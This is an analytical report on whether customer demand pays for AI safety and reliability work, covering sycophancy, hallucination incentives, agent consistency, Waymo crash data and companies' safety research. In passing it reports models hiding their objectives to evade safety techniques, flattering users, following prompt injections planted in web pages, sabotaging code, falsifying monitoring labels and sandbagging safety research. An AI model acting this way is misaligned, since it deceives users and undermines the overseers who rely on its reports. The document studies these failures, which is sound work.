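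Anthropic does not present the market as enough to keep its models safe. Mills reports that the company acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Nolan reports that Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to correct it. Some models have also become better at getting round safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic warns that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. If Anthropic can't measure alignment, its customers have little hope of rewarding it.

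Anthropic lists its concern for safety as a business risk, telling investors that its position could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its competitors unless it gets AI to improve AI. If he is right, Anthropic's managers seem to think investors will see safety spending as a cost. A company that expected customers to repay all of that spending would have good reason to promote it to investors.

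Anthropic's legal structure also leaves room for spending that customers won't repay. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If buyers reliably paid for safety, an ordinary company would do the same work, and much of this structure would be unnecessary. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust makes much difference, because he thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it.

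Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus for the public. The filing focuses on investors because securities law protects people who buy shares. People harmed by an AI system may never have bought anything from its maker.

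### Insurers and shareholders

Insurers need to know how often AI fails, because they lose money when they misjudge it. Some already cover ordinary errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI product performs much worse than it did at the start. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify. Such a policy gives the customer a reason to measure accuracy and the insurer a reason to charge less for a dependable model.

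Other insurers are trying to exclude AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W. R. Berkley and other large insurers had asked regulators to approve their own exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could pay for a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not for thousands of losses caused at the same time by a single developer's mistake.

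According to Nolan's account of its filing, Anthropic also tells investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry. Insurance could therefore help customers reward reliability where errors are frequent, because insurers can collect data on them and spread the risk. It does much less about correlated failures, which worry Amodei most. Excluding AI accidents from coverage might still help, since a company that has to pay for its own accidents has more reason to choose a careful supplier.

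Researchers have little data for measuring how shareholders react to AI accidents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Larger companies do, but their share prices also reflect many other businesses.

The most famous case is hard to interpret. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its new chatbot, Bard, giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. Microsoft had just presented a rival AI search engine, so investors may have cared less about the error than about the chance that Google was falling behind. The share price had recovered by April. As with CrowdStrike, measuring the damage after a week would have overstated how long it lasted.

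### What individual users prefer

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice usually have no way to measure how good the answer is. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines which answers they reward. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

The researchers first tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not.

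Two experiments then measured how flattery affects people. In one, 804 people imagined being in a quarrel from the forum and read an AI answer, chosen at random, that told them they were either right or wrong. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how the people who got the flattering version differed from the rest.

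| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's moral character | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

People preferred the flattering model's answers, which left them more stubborn. They were as likely to call that model "objective" or "fair" as the other model, so they apparently did not notice the flattery. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Many developers also train models on users' ratings, which can make them more sycophantic with each new version.

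The experiments probably overstate how much people dislike an honest model. In the second experiment, the researchers compared the flattering model with one they had told to regard the user as unreasonable, and few people would enjoy talking to such a model for eight rounds. A balanced model that mentioned the other person's point of view might have done better. The effects on quality and trust were also modest, and the researchers measured whether people intended to return rather than whether they did. Users can object when flattery is obvious, as they did to a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

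Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and they got more questions right. A developer that added honest doubt to its answers would therefore help its users but might lose some of their trust. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined human ratings of the kind developers train on and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

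Few studies have asked people how much they would pay for safer AI. In a closely related 2022 study, Pascal König and colleagues asked more than 1,000 Germans to choose between imaginary AI assistants with different features and prices. People were willing to pay for an assistant that could explain its decisions, but not for one that did less damage to the environment. Buyers benefit from explanations themselves, while most of the benefit from lower emissions goes to other people.

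### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

The clearest evidence on whether people pay to protect strangers comes from surveys about self-driving cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked Americans what a car should do if it could avoid killing a group of pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. They ran six online surveys in 2015, with 182 to 451 people in each.

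In the first survey, 76% of people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved. People still leaned towards approval when they imagined a family member in the car with them.

They did not want to buy that car. The table shows people's median ratings of how likely they were to buy various cars, on a scale up to 100.

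| Car | Likelihood of buying |
|---|---|
| Always protects its passengers | 50 |
| Minimises deaths, even by sacrificing the buyer and a relative | 19 |
| Government does not regulate how the car chooses | 59 |
| Government requires the car to minimise deaths | 21 |

The first two rows come from one survey and the last two from another. In a third survey, people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. The typical person gave the self-sacrificing car 50 points when judging how moral it was, 50 when judging how comfortable they were with other people having it, and only 33 when considering buying it.

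Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be safer if everyone bought cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but each buyer does better with a car that protects its passengers. Most respondents also opposed the obvious solution, a law requiring cars to make that sacrifice. The researchers expected self-driving cars to prevent most ordinary crashes, so a law that put people off buying them at all might cause more deaths than it prevented.

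The surveys have clear limits. The researchers paid respondents 25 cents each, nobody bought a car, and hardly any driver will ever face this choice. The researchers also warned that opinions were new and might change. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman later found that people were more willing to support a policy of saving the greater number after considering what they would want if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian. Car buyers, however, know they will be riding in the car.

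Milder versions of the dilemma are much more common. A car that slows down near every school protects children but makes its passenger late. An AI agent that negotiates for the seller of a used car could mention a fault the buyer has overlooked, and the seller would get less money. The seller may agree that agents in general ought to be honest and still choose the one that gets the best price. Accident research would make such an agent do what the seller wants more consistently, which would not help the buyer.

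Cheng and colleagues' experiments also involve a third party, the person the user is quarrelling with. The flattering model's answers were less likely to mention that person or their point of view. Users preferred those answers and were less likely to apologize to the other person.

### Why companies may reward accuracy more than consumers do

Businesses put reliability first in surveys, and many of them pay for expensive models to get it. But people in experiments rated a less accurate answer higher. Much of this difference probably comes from how easily each group can find mistakes.

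Suppose one model gets 2% of invoices wrong and another gets 1% wrong. A company that tries both on 2,000 invoices should find about 40 mistakes from the first and 20 from the second, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. A person who asks each model 50 questions can expect one mistake from the first and one or none from the second, which is too few to tell the models apart. That person may also not recognise a mistake, especially in advice about a marriage. The company loses money on each wrong invoice, while a person who is wrongly told he was right about his marriage may feel better for it.

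The person who picks a company's model is often not the person who talks to it, and so has less reason to be charmed by it. Consumers usually pick the model they talk to. This evidence fits fairly well with Dario Amodei's view that demand favours safety more among businesses than among consumers.

The two groups differ less sharply than this suggests. Programmers can check code by running it, but a law firm may find a contract summary about as hard to check as an individual finds advice about a quarrel. The 15 teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews that had no fixed test set relied partly on user feedback on the agent. If employees rate confident and agreeable answers more highly, as people did in the experiments, a company that chooses its model from their ratings may pay extra for flattery and mistake it for quality. To avoid this, the company needs someone to check a sample of answers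 for accuracy, which costs money and is slowest in fields such as medicine and law, where mistakes matter most.

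## How reliable AI products have become

Unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI in a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). This category covered invented facts, other errors and the work of checking for them. If customers' money pays for accident research, these failures should be getting rarer. Many are, but some much faster than others.

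### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student who guesses on a hard exam. Hallucinations begin in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that saw the date only once has little basis for predicting it. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

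Developers then train the model further, and they could teach it to say that it does not know. But most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose a model can answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test without guessing and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

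| Points for a wrong answer | Score if it admits not knowing the 40 | Average score if it guesses all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 | 60 | 40 |
| −3 | 60 | −20 |

If a test gives one point for a right answer, zero for no answer and minus c for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 75% when c is 3. A buyer could choose c based on its own savings and losses. If a right answer saves a company $5 and a wrong one costs it $15, c should be 3. Kalai and colleagues want the popular benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, because developers already compete on them. They expect less from new hallucination tests, since a model could do badly on those and still lead the main rankings.

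OpenAI compared two of its own models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone the older model was slightly better, though it gave nearly three times as many false answers. If each right answer earned a point and each false answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

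The testing company Artificial Analysis began scoring models in roughly this way in November 2025, using 6,000 questions. Only three models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 out of 100. Developers have released several generations of models since, but the results show how competition can work against honesty, because buyers who chose a model from an ordinary accuracy ranking were rewarding guesses.

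Penalizing confident errors would help only if customers accepted more admissions of uncertainty. Shortly after Kalai and colleagues published their paper, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that people would abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Users tend to trust confident answers more, so training on human ratings can reward a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains. Xing expected businesses in fields such as finance and medicine to be more willing to pay for models that admit uncertainty, because errors cost them more.

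A business can also pass a declined question to an employee. Suppose that costs $3 and a wrong answer costs $50. Over 100 questions, a model that answers them all and gets 8 wrong costs the business $400, while a model that declines 15 and gets 2 wrong costs it $145. Someone asking a chatbot for advice at home has no employee to ask, and may well prefer the first model.

Developers will probably never eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on every possible input. The proof does not establish how often a model must be wrong in ordinary use. The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well which of their answers are right, so how often a model guesses is partly a commercial choice.

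### Getting the same answer twice

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model acted as an agent on 165 general errands that involved browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer service requests, such as changing a booking or paying a refund. The agents attempted every task five times, and the researchers scored them on four qualities that engineers look for in aircraft and nuclear reactors.

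| Quality | What it means for an agent | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It gets the same result every time | Little |
| Robustness | It copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models handled the first two well, but rewording still caused many to fail |
| Predictability | Its stated confidence matches its results | Much better on average, though not always at telling its own successes from its failures |
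| Safety | It seldom breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | Far fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds still the most common |

One measure of consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

Two agents that each succeed in 80% of runs can be very different products. If one always completes the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest, its consistency is 1, and its owner can learn which tasks to give to a person. If the other succeeds in 80% of runs on every task, its consistency is 0.36, and its owner has to check everything.

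Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general errands. The three developers' best models were about equally reliable overall, although Anthropic's had more accurate confidence estimates. This only partly supports Kate Jensen's claim that doing what the customer asked sets suppliers apart.

The study covers few tasks, uses one set of supporting software for each task, and relies on another AI model to judge rule violations. The newest models it tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which their developers have since replaced.

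Newer models are more accurate, but they still give different answers to the same question on different tries. Suppose a model typically gets 97 of 100 questions right on a single try, but only 86 right on every try. A buyer who asked each question once would see about 3 failures and would not learn that the model was unreliable on 14 of the questions.

A test of agents that study satellite images, *EarthRecord* (2026), put 226 questions to each model three times. Its counts give the following rates for four of the models:

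| Model | Right on an average try | Right on all three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 19% |

About four fifths of Opus 5.5's wrong answers came from 20 questions that it got wrong every time. Errors like these are easier to find in testing than errors that appear only sometimes. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, gave mixed results on 83 questions, compared with 13 for Opus 5.5. A customer who pays more therefore gets a more consistent product here, but this advantage may depend on the task, since Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models at least as consistent as larger ones.

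### Better models or more demanding customers

One would expect AI products to make fewer errors if customers were paying for reliability, but errors also fall as models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That is progress in both capability and reliability, and the two cannot be separated using this figure.

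Customers might even make AI products more reliable without paying for any accident research. If they buy the most capable model, its developer can afford to train a larger one that also makes fewer mistakes, without anyone learning why the models fail.

The models that Rabanser and colleagues studied became noticeably better at following rules and stating their confidence accurately, but not at being consistent. They therefore suspect that developers deliberately trained for the first two. Customers have reason to want all three. One possible explanation for the gap is that a business notices a wrong refund as soon as it checks its accounts, but has to run the same task several times to notice inconsistency. Consistency may also be harder to train.

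To separate the effect of customer demand from that of growing AI capability, researchers would need to compare errors that are equally hard to fix but affect different people. If demand drives the improvement, errors that cost customers money should decline faster than errors that cost only outsiders money. None of these studies makes that comparison.

Rabanser and colleagues also point out that people accept less reliable products when they can check the output. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. Demand for reliability should therefore grow as customers hand over more work without checking it.

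### Hostile instructions in web pages and documents

An agent that reads web pages, emails or documents may encounter text that someone planted to make it act against its user. Rabanser and colleagues left such attacks out of their study. The user often bears the loss, so customers have a strong reason to pay for protection. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, scan the agent's inputs for such instructions, and make the agent ask permission before risky steps such as payments.

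Anthropic's own tests showed fast progress against planted instructions in 2025. In August, these attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November, on a different test, Anthropic put the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 at about 1% and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 planted instructions in a year would follow about ten.

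Independent attackers had more success against other defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally let almost no attacks through. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In December 2025, OpenAI said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning. Companies therefore still have reason to limit what their agents can do, as many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did.

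### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have good reason to check their opponents' citations, so court decisions are an unusually good record of the mistakes AI makes in use. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI invented, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed cases.

According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

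The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps adding older decisions to the database. In late December 2025 it held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, a third more than the database held in late December. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow too.

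On the other hand, more lawyers use AI every year. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Even a steady number of cases could therefore mean fewer invented citations per AI-assisted filing, though nobody knows how many such filings there are.

Lawyers may also be checking more carefully. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over fabricated citations (Irish Legal News, *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers by October 2026, 116 of which recorded a professional sanction. Where lawyers had to pay, the median amount was $3,000.

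These penalties fall on the customer, which gives lawyers a reason to find a better tool. But other lawyers can learn little from them about which tool to avoid, because the database does not identify the tool in 466 of its 587 entries. Some of the tools it does name were designed for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal tools that search real case law before answering.

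Invented cases are the easiest legal errors to catch. Hicks describes a 2026 test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A client could lose because of such an error without learning that AI had made it, and the case might never appear in Charlotin's database.

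### Waymo's robotaxis

Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, has one of the best safety records to study in AI, because it publishes both its crashes and its miles. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
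|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so people who had bought nothing benefited at least as much as passengers. A theory based only on what customers pay for would not predict this. Part of the reason may be that a car that detects pedestrians well also detects other hazards well. Waymo also has reasons beyond its fares to avoid hitting people, since victims can sue and California can withdraw its permits. Its rival Cruise lost its permits to run driverless cars in the state in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

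These figures are too limited to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, which is too few for a firm comparison. The figures for human drivers also exclude freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in California only in November 2025.

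On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents had led Waymo to pause freeway rides in May. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every city, although the DMV's order covers only California.

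Waymo's riders pay for more than half a million trips a week, but they can hardly judge how safe the service is. Someone who takes 100 five-mile trips has about a 0.03% chance of being in an injury crash if Waymo drives and about a 0.2% chance if a human does. Almost nobody will notice that difference from experience. Riders may notice when a car brakes badly or blocks traffic, so Waymo has good reason to fix those problems. Riders also like fast trips, which gives Waymo a reason to use freeways before its cars can handle everything that happens there.

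Regulators supplied much of the information and the main penalty. Federal rules require companies to report crashes. The DMV also acted on the freeway incidents, which crash records would not have included because nobody was hurt and nothing collided. The ban makes customer demand a reason for safety work, because Waymo cannot earn money from freeway rides in California until it shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The California Public Utilities Commission separately sets the conditions for charging passengers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new state rules that add stricter safety criteria for permits and require companies to report more data.

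Insurers have provided independent measurements. They pay when the cars they insure hurt strangers, so they have a financial reason to count harm that passengers ignore. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, analyzed about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

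In San Francisco, however, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its comparison for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both could be right, but a buyer's idea of how much safer the cars are would depend heavily on which figure they saw.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so its past safety record may be a poor guide to how safe its cars are now. IIHS found that companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not how far they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates, and a passenger choosing between two robotaxis cannot find out which is safer.

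## Which safety research AI companies do

AI companies' published papers give a better idea of whether customers' money pays for accident research than falling error rates, which cannot show this on their own. The papers are an incomplete record, since companies may hold back work that would help competitors or show attackers how a defence works.

### What three companies published before 2025

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only technical work that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigns each paper to the one category that fits it best.

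They also considered three reasons a company might have to do each kind of research:

- Reputation: the work attracts customers and staff, or prevents an embarrassing failure.
- Regulation: the work helps the company comply with rules it faces or expects.
- Usefulness: the work makes the product better.

The table gives their count, a summary of their view on usefulness, and their forecast.

| Area | Papers | Does it make products more useful? | Forecast |
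|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better ways to train models on people's judgments) | 31 (39%) | Yes, greatly | Stays common |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Indirectly | Stays common |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Yes, in high-stakes uses | Stays common |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Slightly | Stays common |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | No, and it may limit them | Grows |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Yes | Grows |
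| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 (3%) | No | Stays neglected |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Hardly | Grows |
| Model organisms (building a model with a dangerous trait in order to study it) | 1 (1%) | No | Stays neglected |
| Multi-agent safety (harm from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Yes, as agents spread | Stays neglected |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Hardly | Grows |

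Of the 80 papers, 44 are on human feedback, robustness or honesty, the three areas that benefit products most directly. This is roughly what one would expect if customer demand drove the research. Even within human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that already work over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them.

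Interpretability fits this pattern less well. Most customers never see it, and Anthropic wrote most of the papers, so Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain the number of papers, though their analysis of incentives deliberately leaves out the values of founders and employees. Good interpretability work also impresses the researchers a company wants to hire.

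They expected companies to neglect model organisms because a story about a company building a deceptive AI could frighten the public, the results could encourage new regulation, and a company that has documented a danger may find it harder to defend itself in court. Companies also have little reputation at stake in multi-agent safety, because when several companies' systems interact and cause harm, nobody may know which company to blame.

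### How the forecast held up

Anthropic continued to work on model organisms. Delaney and colleagues had thought it might, because Anthropic researchers pioneered the method. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. OpenAI researchers studied how training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on others.

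The forecast was more accurate for the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected to grow. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists work from mid-2026 on blind spots in AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and on models that might deliberately do poor work when asked to help with safety research. Both topics belong to control, a research area that had no papers in the original count. The blog also describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that a developer can switch off, which serves the same purpose as unlearning. Research on honesty was also expected to grow, and one example is a paper on why models guess by Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI.

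Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would study power-seeking once models became capable enough to show it. Anthropic's case studies from July 2026 come close to such research, describing models from several developers that sabotaged code and falsified the labels used to monitor AI.

Safety by design seems to have stayed neglected, and not only at companies. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations, a theoretical field that tries to define ideas such as agency precisely, fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages would fit a total of only 34 papers, so they are an unreliable baseline. The field was also growing quickly, so the number of interpretability papers may well have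 risen even as their share fell.

Companies' work on multi-agent safety is harder to judge. The original count of zero papers missed relevant work that Google DeepMind did before 2024, because that work fell outside the search terms. DeepMind researchers have also written about how markets of AI agents should work, and senior people at both Anthropic and DeepMind sat on the board of a foundation that supports research on cooperation between AI systems.

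### Harms that appear after release

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included the everyday harm from products, most of which Delaney and colleagues left out. Strauss's team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

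The companies wrote fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the universities, but other researchers cited the companies' papers about 50% more in total. About 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', so competition has not stopped companies from doing this research.

AI companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment and pre-release testing, while universities produced almost all the research on ethics and bias. About the risky uses and harms that Strauss and colleagues searched for, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and invented facts, there were few papers from either group: 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Only four papers in the whole collection covered moderation and filtering, which are among the main safeguards in products people use.

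The counts for individual topics are more informative than the overall 4%. Dividing them by each group's total output gives the following rates:

| Papers per 1,000 on generative AI | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |

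(Reward hacking means scoring well in training through a shortcut that does not do the intended task.)

Companies wrote about invented facts and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, and about misinformation at a third of their rate. This is what the market argument would predict, because customers lose money when a model invents a fact, while misinformation mostly harms people who did not buy the model. The results for medicine and finance are harder to explain this way, because hospitals and banks are valuable customers. Companies may study those uses privately, or leave them to the businesses that build medical and financial products. The companies' rates are also based on few papers, 24 for invented facts and coding errors and eight for misinformation.

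Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial pressure and partly to a belief that the greatest danger comes from powerful AI acting on its own. If they are right about the second cause, researchers' beliefs motivate some alignment research, and customer demand explains less of that work.

The study has other limits. An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract and could give each only one category, so research on flattery was sometimes classified as alignment. Companies may also have a great deal of unpublished knowledge about their deployed products. Strauss and colleagues think companies have good reason to withhold it, because logs that reveal bias or manipulation could help someone sue them.

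Since the study ended, companies have published more about how people use their products. Anthropic's website lists 30 posts by its societal impacts team, 50 on alignment, 38 by the team that looks for dangerous capabilities and 35 on interpretability. The *Societal Impacts* page includes research on how independently people let agents work, and data for outside researchers. In October 2026 Anthropic added a report to its *Alignment* page on unintended actions by Claude in tests and inside the company.

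Other harms get little attention from anyone. *Brainrot* (2026) estimates that AI safety papers grew from about 600 in 2022, or 9% of the papers at the conferences it covers, to more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Most of these papers concern dangerous information, discrimination or hate speech, and *Brainrot* argues that addiction and the loss of skills are overlooked. A company has little commercial reason to study addiction, since addicted users keep using its product.

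### Safety that comes with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how much safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They used dozens of language models and worked as follows:

1. They collected each model's scores on standard tests of ability, such as general knowledge and mathematics.
2. They combined the scores into one number, choosing the weights that captured as much as possible of the variation between models. That single number captured about three quarters of it.
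3. They ranked the models by this number and by their score on a safety benchmark.
4. They measured how closely the two rankings matched, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with ability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests whether it can make ordinary moral judgments. This means that a model's rank in ability accounts for about 64% of the variation in its safety rank. Tests of bias, and of resistance to attacks that researchers adapt to each model, correlated much less with ability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse because they knew more.

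Two ways of scoring a model's confidence show how ability can slip into a safety measure. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, and another is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. They are equally honest about what they don't know, and both have a calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of zero. The Brier score instead averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better:

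- First model: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09
- Second model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

The first model looks much safer by this measure only because it knows more. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated very strongly with models' ability, while calibration error barely correlated with it.

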